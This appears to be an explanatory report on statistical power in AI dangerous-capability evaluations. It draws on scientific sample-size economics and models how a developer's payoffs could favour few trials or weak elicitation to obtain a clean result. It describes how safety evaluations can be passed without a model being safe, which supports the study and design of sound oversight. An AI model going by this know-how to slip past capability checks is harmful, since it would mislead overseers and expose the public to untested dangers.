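# Do developers run too few trials of dangerous-capability evaluations, and how would a sample-size audit show it?

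## What a clean test result can and cannot show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. Some evaluations are question sets with graded answers, for instance on how to rescue a failed virology experiment. In others, the model acts as an agent, with software tools and a practice network to break into. In red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get dangerous help from a model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine.

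According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests in chemistry and biology, in-house teams and outside evaluators run the tests, often under heavy time pressure. Several leading companies and government AI safety institutes publish the results in model reports or system cards, and cite those results when making claims about a model's risk.

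### From test to release

Most large developers tie the tests to capability thresholds, written descriptions of abilities that would call for stronger protections. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company gets from test scores to a decision. Before release, every model that the framework covers goes through a suite of automated evaluations. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest a dangerous capability. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If the scores stay below these thresholds, the group may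 conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for deeper testing, or find that the model has crossed a threshold, in which case the company must have adequate safeguards in place before release. The group also weighs other evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic, by contrast, acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

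Crossing a capability threshold seldom stops a model's release, but it does burden the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers released new systems with extra safeguards after failing to rule out that the systems could help novices develop weapons. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the top cybersecurity threshold, "Critical". By then OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, and it planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber abilities at launch. A developer whose model is found to be below the threshold avoids these safeguards, delays and access limits.

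### One model, many outcomes

A language model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so one attempt is not enough to establish what it can do. The model produces text by computing probabilities for the next word fragment and, in normal use, drawing one at random. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore differ within a sentence, and on a long task the differences build up. The model might inspect the right file early in one run and finish the attack, then use its whole budget in the next run on an approach that fails.

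An old disclosure shows how large the variation can be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, goes back to the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic had put 328 prompts to the model, sampled five responses to each, and found four prompts that drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. For one of those four, only about half of the sampled responses went wrong. A tester who drew a single response to that prompt would have had roughly even odds of seeing nothing. (The test measured what the model was willing to say, not what it was able to do, but the randomness is the same.)

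The outcome of one attempt is a sample from an underlying success rate, p, which is the probability that the model succeeds on one attempt under the stated test conditions. Some outside evaluators already report results this way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help with chemical weapons.

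From here on, a trial is one independent attempt by the model at an evaluation task, started afresh. Kaur points out that a red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the previous reply, has run only one trial. A hit is a trial in which the model shows the dangerous capability, and a clean result is a set of trials with no hits. The threshold rate is the success rate at or above which the capability counts as present. Choosing it is a judgment about harm as much as about statistics, because an attacker who can rerun the model at will may be satisfied with a tool that works one time in ten.

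A rule-out claim is a developer's statement that test results show the model lacks a capability or stays below a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say, preferably before the test, what score would justify one. These claims vary in strength. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a heading that reads "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and it lists among its limitations the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than the company believes. Some rule-out claims rest on a comparison between models rather than an absence of hits. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common approach in which the evaluator checks whether a new model scores lower than an older one already judged safe enough to release.

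### The arithmetic

Suppose a model has success rate p. It fails on one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it fails on all of them is that number multiplied by itself once for each trial, so for n trials

P(clean result) = (1 − p)^n.

If a model succeeds one time in ten (p = 0.1), the chance of a clean result in 10 trials is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. It takes 29 trials to bring that chance down to about 5 percent.

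| Success rate on one trial | 1 trial | 5 trials | 10 trials | 29 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 37% |

The top row shows that a few trials are enough to detect a strong, reliable capability. The problem is in the bottom row. A model that succeeds in 1 of every 100 attempts will usually show no successes in 29 trials, but an attacker who can make a few hundred attempts will usually get at least one.

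Kaur calls the probability in the table "false certification" and computes it for the sizes of real public test sets. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a model that gives a harmful output 1 time in 100 has only a 0.5 percent chance of giving none in the test. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance is 59 percent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 95 percent. Kaur concludes that a clean result on a decent number of trials is strong evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. The calculation assumes that the prompts behave as independent trials. If many prompts are paraphrases of one another, a clean result is more likely than the formula gives, and so is weaker evidence.

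The same formula gives a test's power, which is the probability that the test detects an effect or capability of a given size when it is there. If a single hit counts as detection, the power against a success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.1, that is 65 percent for 10 trials and 95 percent for 29. Evaluators can calculate this in advance, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises them to do so before commissioning an evaluation.

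A small clinical trial that fails to find an effect does not show that the drug has none. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) compares two imaginary trials of the same drug. Both estimate that the drug cuts the rate of bad outcomes to 0.82 of its usual level. With 500 patients, the range of plausible values is 0.55 to 1.18, so the drug might help a great deal or do some harm, and the guide classes the trial as inconclusive. With 4,500 patients, the range is 0.74 to 0.91, which shows that the drug works.

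Many evaluations produce a score rather than a success or failure, but the same arithmetic applies if a trial is a complete run of the test and a hit is a run that scores above the threshold. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a model averages 47.3 percent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a best run of 68.8 percent. In another, a score below 60 percent rules out a capability. By that threshold, the first model's average would rule out the capability, but its best run would not. If run scores follow a bell curve with that mean and spread, about 6 percent of runs score above 60 percent. There would then be an 83 percent chance that three runs all score below 60 percent, and a slightly better than even chance that ten runs all do. It is debatable whether the average or the best run should decide, but McCaslin and colleagues lean towards giving extra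 weight to the best run where one dangerous answer could do great damage.

### Two ways to be wrong

Running too few trials can lead an evaluator to declare a capable model safe. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts will fail ten trials in a row 35 percent of the time, and so appear harmless. More trials reduce that chance. An evaluator can also declare a safe model dangerous, but a model that cannot do the task will fail however many trials are run, so a false alarm must come from a faulty grader or a badly built task.

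If an evaluator treats any hit as proof that the capability is present, running more trials makes a false alarm more likely, which favours developers who run few. Suppose the threshold rate is 10 percent and the model's true rate is 1 percent, safely below it. Under that rule, 29 trials will produce a false alarm 25 percent of the time, and 100 trials will produce one 63 percent of the time. This is a reason to compare the number of hits with the threshold rate instead of treating the first hit as decisive, but it is a poor reason to stop early.

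How much evidence is enough depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If the first error is L times as bad as the second, Kaur's rule is to release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to L or lower. The 35 percent in the table above is the chance of a clean result given a capable model. The chance that the model is capable given a clean result also depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose a model was equally likely to have p = 0.1 or no capability at all. Ten clean trials lower the odds that it is capable to about 1 to 3, and 29 clean trials lower them to about 1 to 21. Neither result is enough to justify release if an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a delay.

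More trials cannot remove every doubt about a clean result. Kaur stresses that the success rate, p, depends on the prompts, tools and scoring rule as well as the model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to draw out a model's full ability. If it is weak, even a thousand clean trials show only that the model fails under weak elicitation. OpenAI therefore treats the ability it elicits in any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Kaur suggests checking the procedure by running it on a model already known to have the capability. If the procedure misses the capability there, a clean result on the new model means very little.

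### Which result pays

The word "positive" is confusing in this subject. In a scientific journal, a positive result means that the study found an effect, such as a drug working. Positive results get published, and economists have modelled how many observations a scientist will collect when only those results are rewarded. In a capability evaluation, the corresponding finding is a hit, which a developer seeking release usually does not want. That developer is rewarded for a clean result, which a medical laboratory would call negative. The terms "hit" and "clean result" avoid this confusion.

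Developers do announce dangerous capabilities, and a model that finds security flaws is worth money to the people who have to fix them. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI reported a perfect score on a benchmark for developing exploits. But a handful of trials is enough to reveal a capability that strong, so the announcement is weak evidence about how developers treat a model whose success rate is near the threshold. Near the threshold, the number of trials can determine whether the result is clean. For any success rate p above zero, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials, (1 − p)^n, falls with every trial added, so a developer that wants a clean result has a better chance of getting one if it stops sooner.

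Whether developers in fact stop sooner is a separate matter, which involves asking whether the payoffs push trial counts down and, if they do, whether an outsider could tell. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Working out why a company ran ten trials rather than thirty is harder still, because a short run looks much the same from outside whether the developer ran out of money or preferred not to know.

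## Why scientists paid only for positive findings choose small samples

Scientists have to decide when to stop collecting data. In 1879 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce remarked that the economics of research are entirely different when the investigator wants personal distinction rather than truth. Several modern models describe this difference. The simplest has two equations, one for a scientist's profit and one for the chance of publication. Braganza (2020) uses it in *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* to argue that a scientist paid only for positive findings will often profit most from a sample far too small to answer the question.

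### The model

A scientist tests a hypothesis by comparing two groups, say treated and untreated mice. If the difference between the groups is statistically significant, a journal publishes the finding and the publication brings in grant money. If it is not, the study earns nothing. The profit from one study is

Profit = IF × TPR(s) − s.

Here s is the sample size in each group. Braganza counts money in sample pairs, one observation from each group, so a study with s observations per group costs s. IF, the income factor, is the number of pairs that the income from one publication buys. TPR(s), the total publishable rate, is the chance that a study of size s gives a positive result:

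TPR(s) = α × (1 − b) + power(s) × b.

The base rate, b, is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If a hypothesis is false, the study still gives a positive result with probability α, which is 5 percent by convention. If the hypothesis is true, the study detects the effect with a probability called its power. Power depends on s and on the effect size d, which is the true difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation within them.

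A bigger sample raises only the second term, which can never exceed b, while every added pair raises the cost by one. At some sample size, the next pair costs more than it brings in. Braganza calls the most profitable size the equilibrium sample size. The code in an earlier version of the paper, *Economically rational sample-size choice and irreproducibility* (Braganza, 2019), finds it by trying every even number from 4 to 998.

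### A worked example

Braganza's main example has a medium effect (d = 0.5), an income of 200 pairs per publication and α = 0.05. The table gives the profit, in pairs, when one in five of a field's hypotheses is true and when half are.

| Sample size per group | Power | Profit at b = 0.2 | Profit at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 34% | 2 | 19 |
| 45 | 65% | −11 | 25 |
| 64 | 80% | −24 | 21 |
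| 100 | 94% | −54 | −1 |

At b = 0.2 the best choice is 4 per group, the smallest the model allows. An extra pair adds at most about 1.6 percentage points of power. Multiplied by 200 and by 0.2, that gain is worth less than 0.7 of the cost of a pair, so every addition loses money. At b = 0.5 the same gain is worth two and a half times as much, and adding pairs raises profit until the sample reaches roughly 45 per group. At that size, the study still misses a real effect about a third of the time. Scientists conventionally aim for 80 percent power, which takes 64 per group and would lower this scientist's profit by the cost of 4 pairs.

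When one in five tested effects is real (b = 0.2), a study with 4 per group has a 1.9 percent chance of a true positive and a 4 percent chance of a false positive, so about two-thirds of the scientist's published findings are wrong. With 64 per group, four-fifths would be right, but the scientist would lose the cost of 24 pairs on each study.

False positives bring in income at any sample size because the threshold for significance adjusts to the sample. With 4 per group, the observed difference must exceed about 1.7 standard deviations to be significant, while with 64 per group, 0.35 is enough. Chance alone produces a significant difference 5 percent of the time in either case. A laboratory that tested only false hypotheses would therefore still publish one study in twenty, for an average income of 10 pairs per study, and it would keep most of that income by using the smallest sample it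 could.

The income from false positives does not vary with s, so it does not affect which sample size is best in Braganza's equation. But it does make tiny studies profitable. At b = 0.2, a study with 4 per group earns 8 pairs from false positives and 3.7 from true ones, and without the false positives a study of any size would lose money.

### One study or a whole budget

Braganza's scientist considers one study at a time. A scientist with a fixed budget can also choose between one large study and several small ones, which pushes sample sizes down further. In the field where half the hypotheses are true, a study with 45 per group has a 35 percent chance of a positive result. The same money would buy eleven studies with 4 per group, which would average 0.78 positive results. But once setting up a study costs as much as about seven pairs, the study with 45 per group gives more publications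 for the money.

*Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models a scientist who divides a budget between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which check old ones. Novel findings earn a bonus, each study has a set-up cost, and journals are somewhat more willing to accept larger studies. With values taken from the scientific literature, the scientist's best strategy is to spend most of the budget on exploratory studies with 10 to 40 percent power, and about half of the published findings are then wrong.

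False positives matter more in Higginson and Munafò's model than in Braganza's. They calculate that the best sample size would quadruple if false positives did not count towards a scientist's career. When scientists can always start another study, each one has a 5 percent chance of a positive result by luck, so splitting the budget among more, smaller studies gives them more chances.

A third model, in *The world of research has gone berserk* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018), also has a budget and a set-up cost, and again high power is more attractive when the set-up cost is high. Campbell and Gustafson illustrate how little a scientist gains from more power with a field where 10 percent of hypotheses are true. Raising power from 55 to 85 percent there more than doubles the sample but raises the chance of publication only from 10 to 13 percent.

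### Simulated fields

No one knows the true values of b, d and IF across science, so Braganza drew 1,000 combinations at a time from several plausible distributions and found the best sample size for each combination. Effect sizes followed published data and were mostly medium to large, and income factors stayed below 1,000. For the base rate, Braganza tried an even spread, a mixture of low and high values, a distribution with most values near 0.1, and one in which 90 percent of studies were exploratory and the rest confirmatory.

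Under all of them, most studies had either very low or very high power. As b rises, the best sample size stays at the minimum, then climbs steeply over a narrow range and levels off. In the worked example, the climb starts between b = 0.3 and b = 0.4. Few combinations fall within the steep part, so few studies have intermediate power.

Under the last two distributions of b, which Braganza considers the most realistic, the share of published positive findings that are true ranged from 0.26 to 0.40. This is an upper limit on the share that would replicate, since even a perfect repeat can confirm only true findings. Because the published effect sizes used in the simulation are probably too high, Braganza thinks the real figures are more likely to be lower than higher. The simulation also leaves out selective analysis, which would produce more false positives.

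### Predictions and evidence

Braganza derives five predictions and sets each against what one would expect if scientists chose sample sizes for scientific reasons.

| Quantity | If money drives the choice | If science drives it | Evidence Braganza cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Smaller samples for unlikely hypotheses | Larger samples for unlikely hypotheses | Prestigious journals, which favour novelty, have smaller samples |
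| Effect size | Larger samples for larger effects | Smaller samples for larger effects | Larger reported effects go with smaller samples |
| Income per publication | Larger samples where income is higher | No relation | Only indirect |
| Power | Two clusters, low and high | One cluster near 80% | Two clusters in several fields |
| Replication | Below half | Above half | 11% to 62% |

The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. Campbell and Gustafson also cite work that finds smaller samples and lower power in high-impact journals. But *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites studies that found no difference in power between high-impact and other journals.

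The model's second prediction is that samples grow with effect size, because a large effect makes each extra observation more productive. It predicts small samples for small effects only when the income from a publication doesn't cover a proper study. The data show the opposite pattern, with larger effects in smaller samples. Braganza attributes this to the winner's curse, the tendency of small studies to reach significance only when luck has inflated the effect. In the worked example, with 4 per group and a true effect of 0.5, a study needs an estimate of at least 1.7 to be publishable, more than three times the true effect. Small studies would therefore report large effects even if every study in the field examined the same effect. This is a fair reason to distrust the correlation, but the correlation still doesn't support the model. It may also arise because scientists who know an effect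 is large need fewer observations. Braganza suggests taking effect sizes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies, and comparing them with the original sample sizes in each subfield.

Braganza knew of no direct evidence on income. The closest is a study by Sassenberg and Ditrich, which found that social psychologists used larger samples when each participant cost less. When participants cost less, the income from one publication pays for more of them, as the model requires. But researchers on a limited budget would recruit more participants at a lower cost whatever they hoped to find, so the result cannot separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of cost.

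Reviews of power fit the fourth prediction well. In neuroscience, average power in various subfields ranges from 8 to 31 percent, and the surveys Braganza cites show no cluster around 80 percent. But habit could also explain this pattern. If every laboratory in a field used 20 subjects per group, power would be about 9 percent for an effect of 0.2 and 87 percent for an effect of 1.0. A field with some small effects and some large ones would then show two clusters, even if no one had calculated which sample size was most profitable.

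Low replication rates also have many possible causes. Braganza cites rates of 11 and 22 percent from two drug-industry efforts, and 36, 61 and 62 percent from academic efforts in psychology, economics and social science. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) argues that journals' preference for significant results is unlikely to explain low rates, and that a model without any manipulation of results fully accounts for the shortfall in experimental economics. Its main illustration gives every study the same precision, so it does not examine Braganza's mechanism, in which the preference for significant results influences the earlier choice of sample size. Still, the paper's argument implies that a low replication rate is poor evidence for that mechanism.

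Later work in economics supports the link between sample size and replication but does little to explain why samples are small. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) finds that, across seven applications, the predicted chance of replication rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the median sample size. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) estimates that doubling economists' samples would raise average power by 17.3 percentage points in studies that are not randomised trials, and by considerably less in randomised trials. The smaller gain for trials does not by itself show that their samples are big enough, because power responds weakly to sample size when power is very low as well as when it is very high. In the worked example, going from 4 to 8 per group adds only about 6 points, while going from 20 to 40 adds 26.

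All five patterns were at least partly known before Braganza wrote the model. A harder test would fit the model and its rivals to the observed distribution of power, then check whether the implied values of b, d and IF match independent measurements. Braganza proposed this test in 2020, and none of the later studies described here attempts it.

### Choice or selection

If funding is uncertain, laboratories that happen to use profitable sample sizes survive more often, and their students copy those sizes. Braganza's argument therefore does not assume that scientists calculate a profit curve, which few do.

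Smaldino and McElreath simulated this kind of selection with a hundred laboratories that test hypotheses and publish positive results. The laboratories with the most credit pass their methods on to new ones. Over time, laboratories put in less effort and the share of false discoveries rises, though no one cheats or plans ahead. Making half of all studies replications slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description. They found a coding error in the original that had hidden a temporary boom in replications, but the main conclusion held.

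Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is better evidence for selection than for small samples. Its "effort" variable covers everything a laboratory does to avoid false positives, and when they let power evolve while holding effort fixed, power went up. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, gives more direct evidence about small samples, because its simulated scientists' sample sizes evolve. Samples shrink when the first to publish takes the reward. Higher set-up costs weaken the effect, which is consistent with the budget arithmetic.

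Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24 percent, with no sign of improvement, even though methodologists complained about it throughout. We would expect this if scientists gain by using small samples, but also if they can't afford large ones.

Experiments can separate the two because the experimenter sets both the reward and the cost. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), 260 students guessed the majority colour in a grid of 25 hidden tiles. They could uncover tiles one at a time before guessing, and they gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Some also raced against the record of an earlier player and scored nothing if that player had already guessed correctly.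 These students uncovered fewer tiles and made more mistakes than the others, so a change in rewards alone can make people gather less evidence. However, the game rewarded speed, and a correct guess earned the same whether it was yellow or blue, so the experiment does not test what happens when only one kind of answer is rewarded.

There is also field evidence on speed, from Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, a study of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, scientists in the most competitive races deposited their results two months faster than others, and their work was significantly lower in quality. It is less clear whether paying for positive findings changes sample sizes in real laboratories. A 2019 review, *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve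 data reliability*, concluded that it was unknown how far such incentives affect what researchers do. *Finding the right power balance* points out that funders see small studies as good value for money and that ethics committees often prefer them. These preferences would keep samples small even if scientists were paid equally for positive and negative findings.

### Where the true hypotheses come from

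Braganza treats b as a property of the field that scientists cannot change. In practice, scientists choose which hypotheses to test, and those who test likelier ones will publish more often and find larger samples worth the cost.

How much this matters depends on what journals reward. In Campbell and Gustafson's model, the researcher picks both the power of a study and how probable its hypothesis is, and journals prefer surprising results. The stronger that preference, the more researchers choose improbable hypotheses and the less reliable published findings become. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reach a more optimistic result. When laboratories in their model can use theory to pick better hypotheses, high effort returns and false positives fall to a technical minimum, even without replication. Being able to choose between a better and a worse set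 of hypotheses improves the quality of science more than being given the better set. Assuming a fixed base rate therefore affects the conclusions, and Braganza's result holds up best in fields that reward surprise and have little theory to guide them.

Braganza also fixes the smallest allowed sample, at 4, but notes that each field has its own convention. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* reports that editors and reviewers in psychology now commonly reject papers with small samples. When scientists in the model do best by choosing the minimum, a rule like this determines their sample size. But it can also make them stop testing unlikely hypotheses. In the worked example at b = 0.2, every study loses money if the minimum is 24 per group, so a scientist motivated by money would not run one. Campbell and Gustafson find a milder effect in their model. When journals ask for adequate power, published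 findings become more reliable, but the number of true and surprising discoveries falls by 7 to 48 percent.

### Paying for well-supported negatives

Braganza's preferred remedy is to change what scientists are rewarded for, using conditional equivalence testing. *Conditional equivalence testing* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) proposed the procedure as a publication policy. Before collecting data, the scientist names a margin, Δ, the smallest effect that would matter.

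1. Run the usual significance test. If it finds a difference, the result is positive.
2. If it does not, test whether the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ. This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect above the margin and one to rule out an effect below it.
3. If both succeed, the result is negative, meaning that the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.
4. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

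Ordinary testing does not distinguish between the last two outcomes. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes confusing them as one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

In Braganza's version, journals publish positive and negative results and reject inconclusive ones. Larger samples become worth paying for because only a large sample can rule out an effect. The change is greatest where true hypotheses are rare, because most of the possible income there comes from showing that hypotheses are false. With an income factor of 100, a large effect (d = 1) and b of 0.2 or less, power at the most profitable sample size rises from about 20 percent to about 100 percent. When Δ equals d, at least 90 percent of published positive findings are true in every simulated setting except the one with low income per publication.

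The most profitable sample also jumps in the worked example. If b = 0.2 and Δ = 0.5, it rises from 4 per group to between 75 and 80, which gives power of about 87 percent. The expected profit rises from 8 pairs to about 95.

When Braganza halves the margin to 0.25 in this example, ruling out an effect takes so many observations that the most profitable sample size does not change. But a finding of "no effect larger than Δ" is not very informative if the margin, Δ, is large. Campbell and Gustafson call the choice of margin one of the hardest parts of the procedure. Some fields have an agreed margin, such as the 20 percent difference that regulators allow when they compare how the body absorbs two versions of a drug, but many do not. Funders would also have to value published negative results as much as positive ones, which Braganza admits may be hard to arrange.

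Registered reports address the problem by having the journal accept a study before anyone has collected data and publish it whatever the result. The journal usually requires a planned power of at least 90 percent. Campbell and Gustafson object that this requirement excludes researchers with expensive methods, and that authors can adjust the effect size they expect until they can afford the required sample.

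Both schemes attach a condition to the payment, and the model shows why they need one. Suppose journals published every non-significant result, however small the study, and each earned half as much as a positive finding. Using a bigger sample to turn a negative result into a positive one would then gain the scientist only the difference between the two payments. In the field where half the hypotheses are true, that cuts the most profitable sample from about 45 per group to 4. If negative results paid as much as positive ones, income would not depend on the data, and the smallest study would always be the most profitable. An AI developer that may release a model after any clean result, however few the trials, has an even worse incentive, because a negative result is more profitable for it than a positive one.

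## How the choice changes when a clean result pays

The equation below, which is similar to Braganza's, can describe how many trials an AI developer would run if it preferred a clean result. It was derived for this report, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

### The developer's payoff

A developer has finished training an AI model and does not know whether it is dangerous. With probability b, the model has the dangerous capability and produces a hit on each trial with probability p. Otherwise it cannot do the task at all and never produces a hit. The developer runs n trials, which cost c each. What it earns depends on the model and on what the trials find:

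- If the model is safe, every trial is clean. The developer releases it at once and earns V.
- If the model is dangerous and a trial produces a hit, the developer has to delay the release, build safeguards and give up some sales. Together these cost H, so it earns V − H.
- If the model is dangerous and every trial is clean, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n, the developer releases it without safeguards. L is the loss that the developer then expects to bear itself, for instance through lawsuits, fines and departing customers, so it earns V − L.

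Weighting each outcome by its probability and subtracting the cost of the trials gives

Expected payoff = V − bH − b(L − H)(1 − p)^n − cn.

L includes harm to other people only to the extent that the developer pays for that harm or cares about it. A hit spares the developer L but imposes H, so the developer has a reason to look for one only if L is greater than H.

### When a hit costs more than a dangerous release

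If L is no larger than H, finding the capability brings the developer no gain, and every trial lowers its expected payoff. With b = 0.1, p = 0.1, c = 1, H = 1,000 and L = 500, a developer that runs no trials loses 50 on average, because it has a one in ten chance of losing 500. It loses 93 with 10 trials and 127 with 29. Even if trials were free, it would lose 83 with 10 and 98 with 29, so running none would still be better. The developer therefore does best with the fewest trials that regulators, customers or its own policy will accept, which is zero if none of them requires any.

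Braganza's scientist can also choose the minimum sample size, but only because further observations cost more than they bring in. That scientist has more reason to collect a larger sample when the hypothesis is more likely to be true, whereas the developer has less reason to run each trial when danger is more likely, because the trial is then more likely to produce a hit.

The economics paper *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm in much the same position. The firm earns the same from a product whether the product is good or bad for society, which amounts to setting L at zero. Without regulation, the firm launches the product immediately and never withdraws it.

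In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) add an evaluator, such as a drug regulator, who decides whether to approve the product. The firm pays for the research, and the results are public. The firm tests only to persuade the evaluator, and it stops as soon as the evaluator would rather approve than reject. If a bad approval does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the firm stops when the evaluator is 90 percent sure the product is good. At that point, the evaluator gains nothing on average by approving, because the expected harm equals the expected good. For an AI model that is equally likely to succeed on 10 percent of attempts or on none, 21 clean trials would be enough to reach 90 percent.

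### When a dangerous release costs more

If L exceeds H, the developer has a reason to look for hits. Another trial is worth its cost as long as it prevents a larger expected loss. Setting the two equal gives the best number of trials,

n* = ln[b(L − H)λ/c] / λ, where λ = −ln(1 − p).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and λ is close to p when p is small. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, no trial is worth running, so the developer runs none.

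If L rises to 3,000 and the other values stay the same, the developer's best choice becomes 29 trials, and it misses a dangerous model about 5 percent of the time. If the developer bore the whole loss to society, and that loss were 100,000, it would run 66 trials and miss 0.1 percent. A developer that bears 3 percent of the harm therefore runs 44 percent as many trials but misses about fifty times as many dangerous models. The 37 trials it leaves out would cost 37 and cut society's expected loss from about 470 to about 10.

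The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change from b = p = 0.1, c = 1 | Trials if L = 3,000 | Chance of a miss | Trials if L = 100,000 | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 5% | 66 | 0.1% |
| b = 0.5 | 44 | 1% | 81 | 0.02% |
| b = 0.01 | 7 | 48% | 44 | 1% |
| p = 0.5 | 7 | 0.8% | 13 | 0.01% |
| p = 0.01 | 69 | 50% | 458 | 1% |
| p = 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 2,292 | 10% |
| c = 0.1 | 51 | 0.5% | 88 | 0.01% |
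| c = 10 | 7 | 48% | 44 | 1% |

The trial counts vary too much for either 29 or 66 to be a recommendation. In every row, the developer runs fewer trials than it would if it bore the full loss. The gap is widest for capabilities that rarely appear in a trial. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the developer runs more trials, but below about 0.005 it runs none, because a single trial has too little chance of finding anything.

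These results don't depend much on fixing the number of trials in advance. A developer that can stop at its first hit would plan for 30 trials instead of 29. The results depend more on the developer knowing p, the rate at which a dangerous model succeeds. A developer that expects a rate of one in two will run 7 trials, which have a 48 percent chance of missing a model that succeeds one time in ten.

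The rows for b = 0.01 and c = 10 are identical because b, L − H and c affect the answer only through the ratio b(L − H)/c. Cutting L − H to a tenth of its value would also give 7 trials. A developer that ran seven trials could therefore have thought danger unlikely, found trials expensive or had little to lose.

One way to get more trials is to raise L by making developers pay for the harm their models do. But b is the developer's own belief, so an optimist who puts it at 0.01 will run 7 trials, while a developer who puts it at 0.1 will run 29. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds a similar problem with taxing AI developers for the harm they cause. Developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect, so taxes alone do not produce the best outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first choose between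 immediate release and a restricted trial period, then use what it learns from the trial to decide whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

Liability may also discourage testing. Henry and colleagues find that when a good product brings society large benefits that the firm cannot capture, the threat of liability leaves the firm too little reason to do the research. The payoff formula omits this effect because it assumes the developer always releases the model eventually.

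### When the developer has to show that the rate is low

So far, any clean result has been enough for release. Suppose instead that the developer may release without extra safeguards only if the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, the highest rate still compatible with its results, is below 5 percent. Ten clean trials are then too few. The developer needs at least 59 trials with no hits, 93 with one and 124 with two.

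| Trials | Hits allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 5% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 5% |

More trials now help a developer whose model is well below the threshold. Suppose again that each trial costs 1 and that passing saves the developer H = 1,000. If the developer expects a hit rate of 1 percent, it gains about 490 on average from 59 trials and about 750 from 124. It gains the most from 181 trials, where it can still pass with four hits. If any clean result were enough and L were below H, the same developer would run as few trials as possible.

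A developer whose model succeeds 5 percent of the time gains nothing from a larger test, because its chance of passing stays at about 5 percent. If it takes the test at all, it will choose the cheapest version. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about medicine, where a company testing a drug it knew was worthless would prefer small, cheap trials. A developer that volunteers for 124 trials therefore gives some sign that it expects its model to pass.

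The requirement doesn't depend on what the developer believes about b or on how much harm the developer would have to pay for. But it rewards a low measured success rate, which a developer can get by using weak elicitation as well as by building a safer model.

### Gambling on a pass

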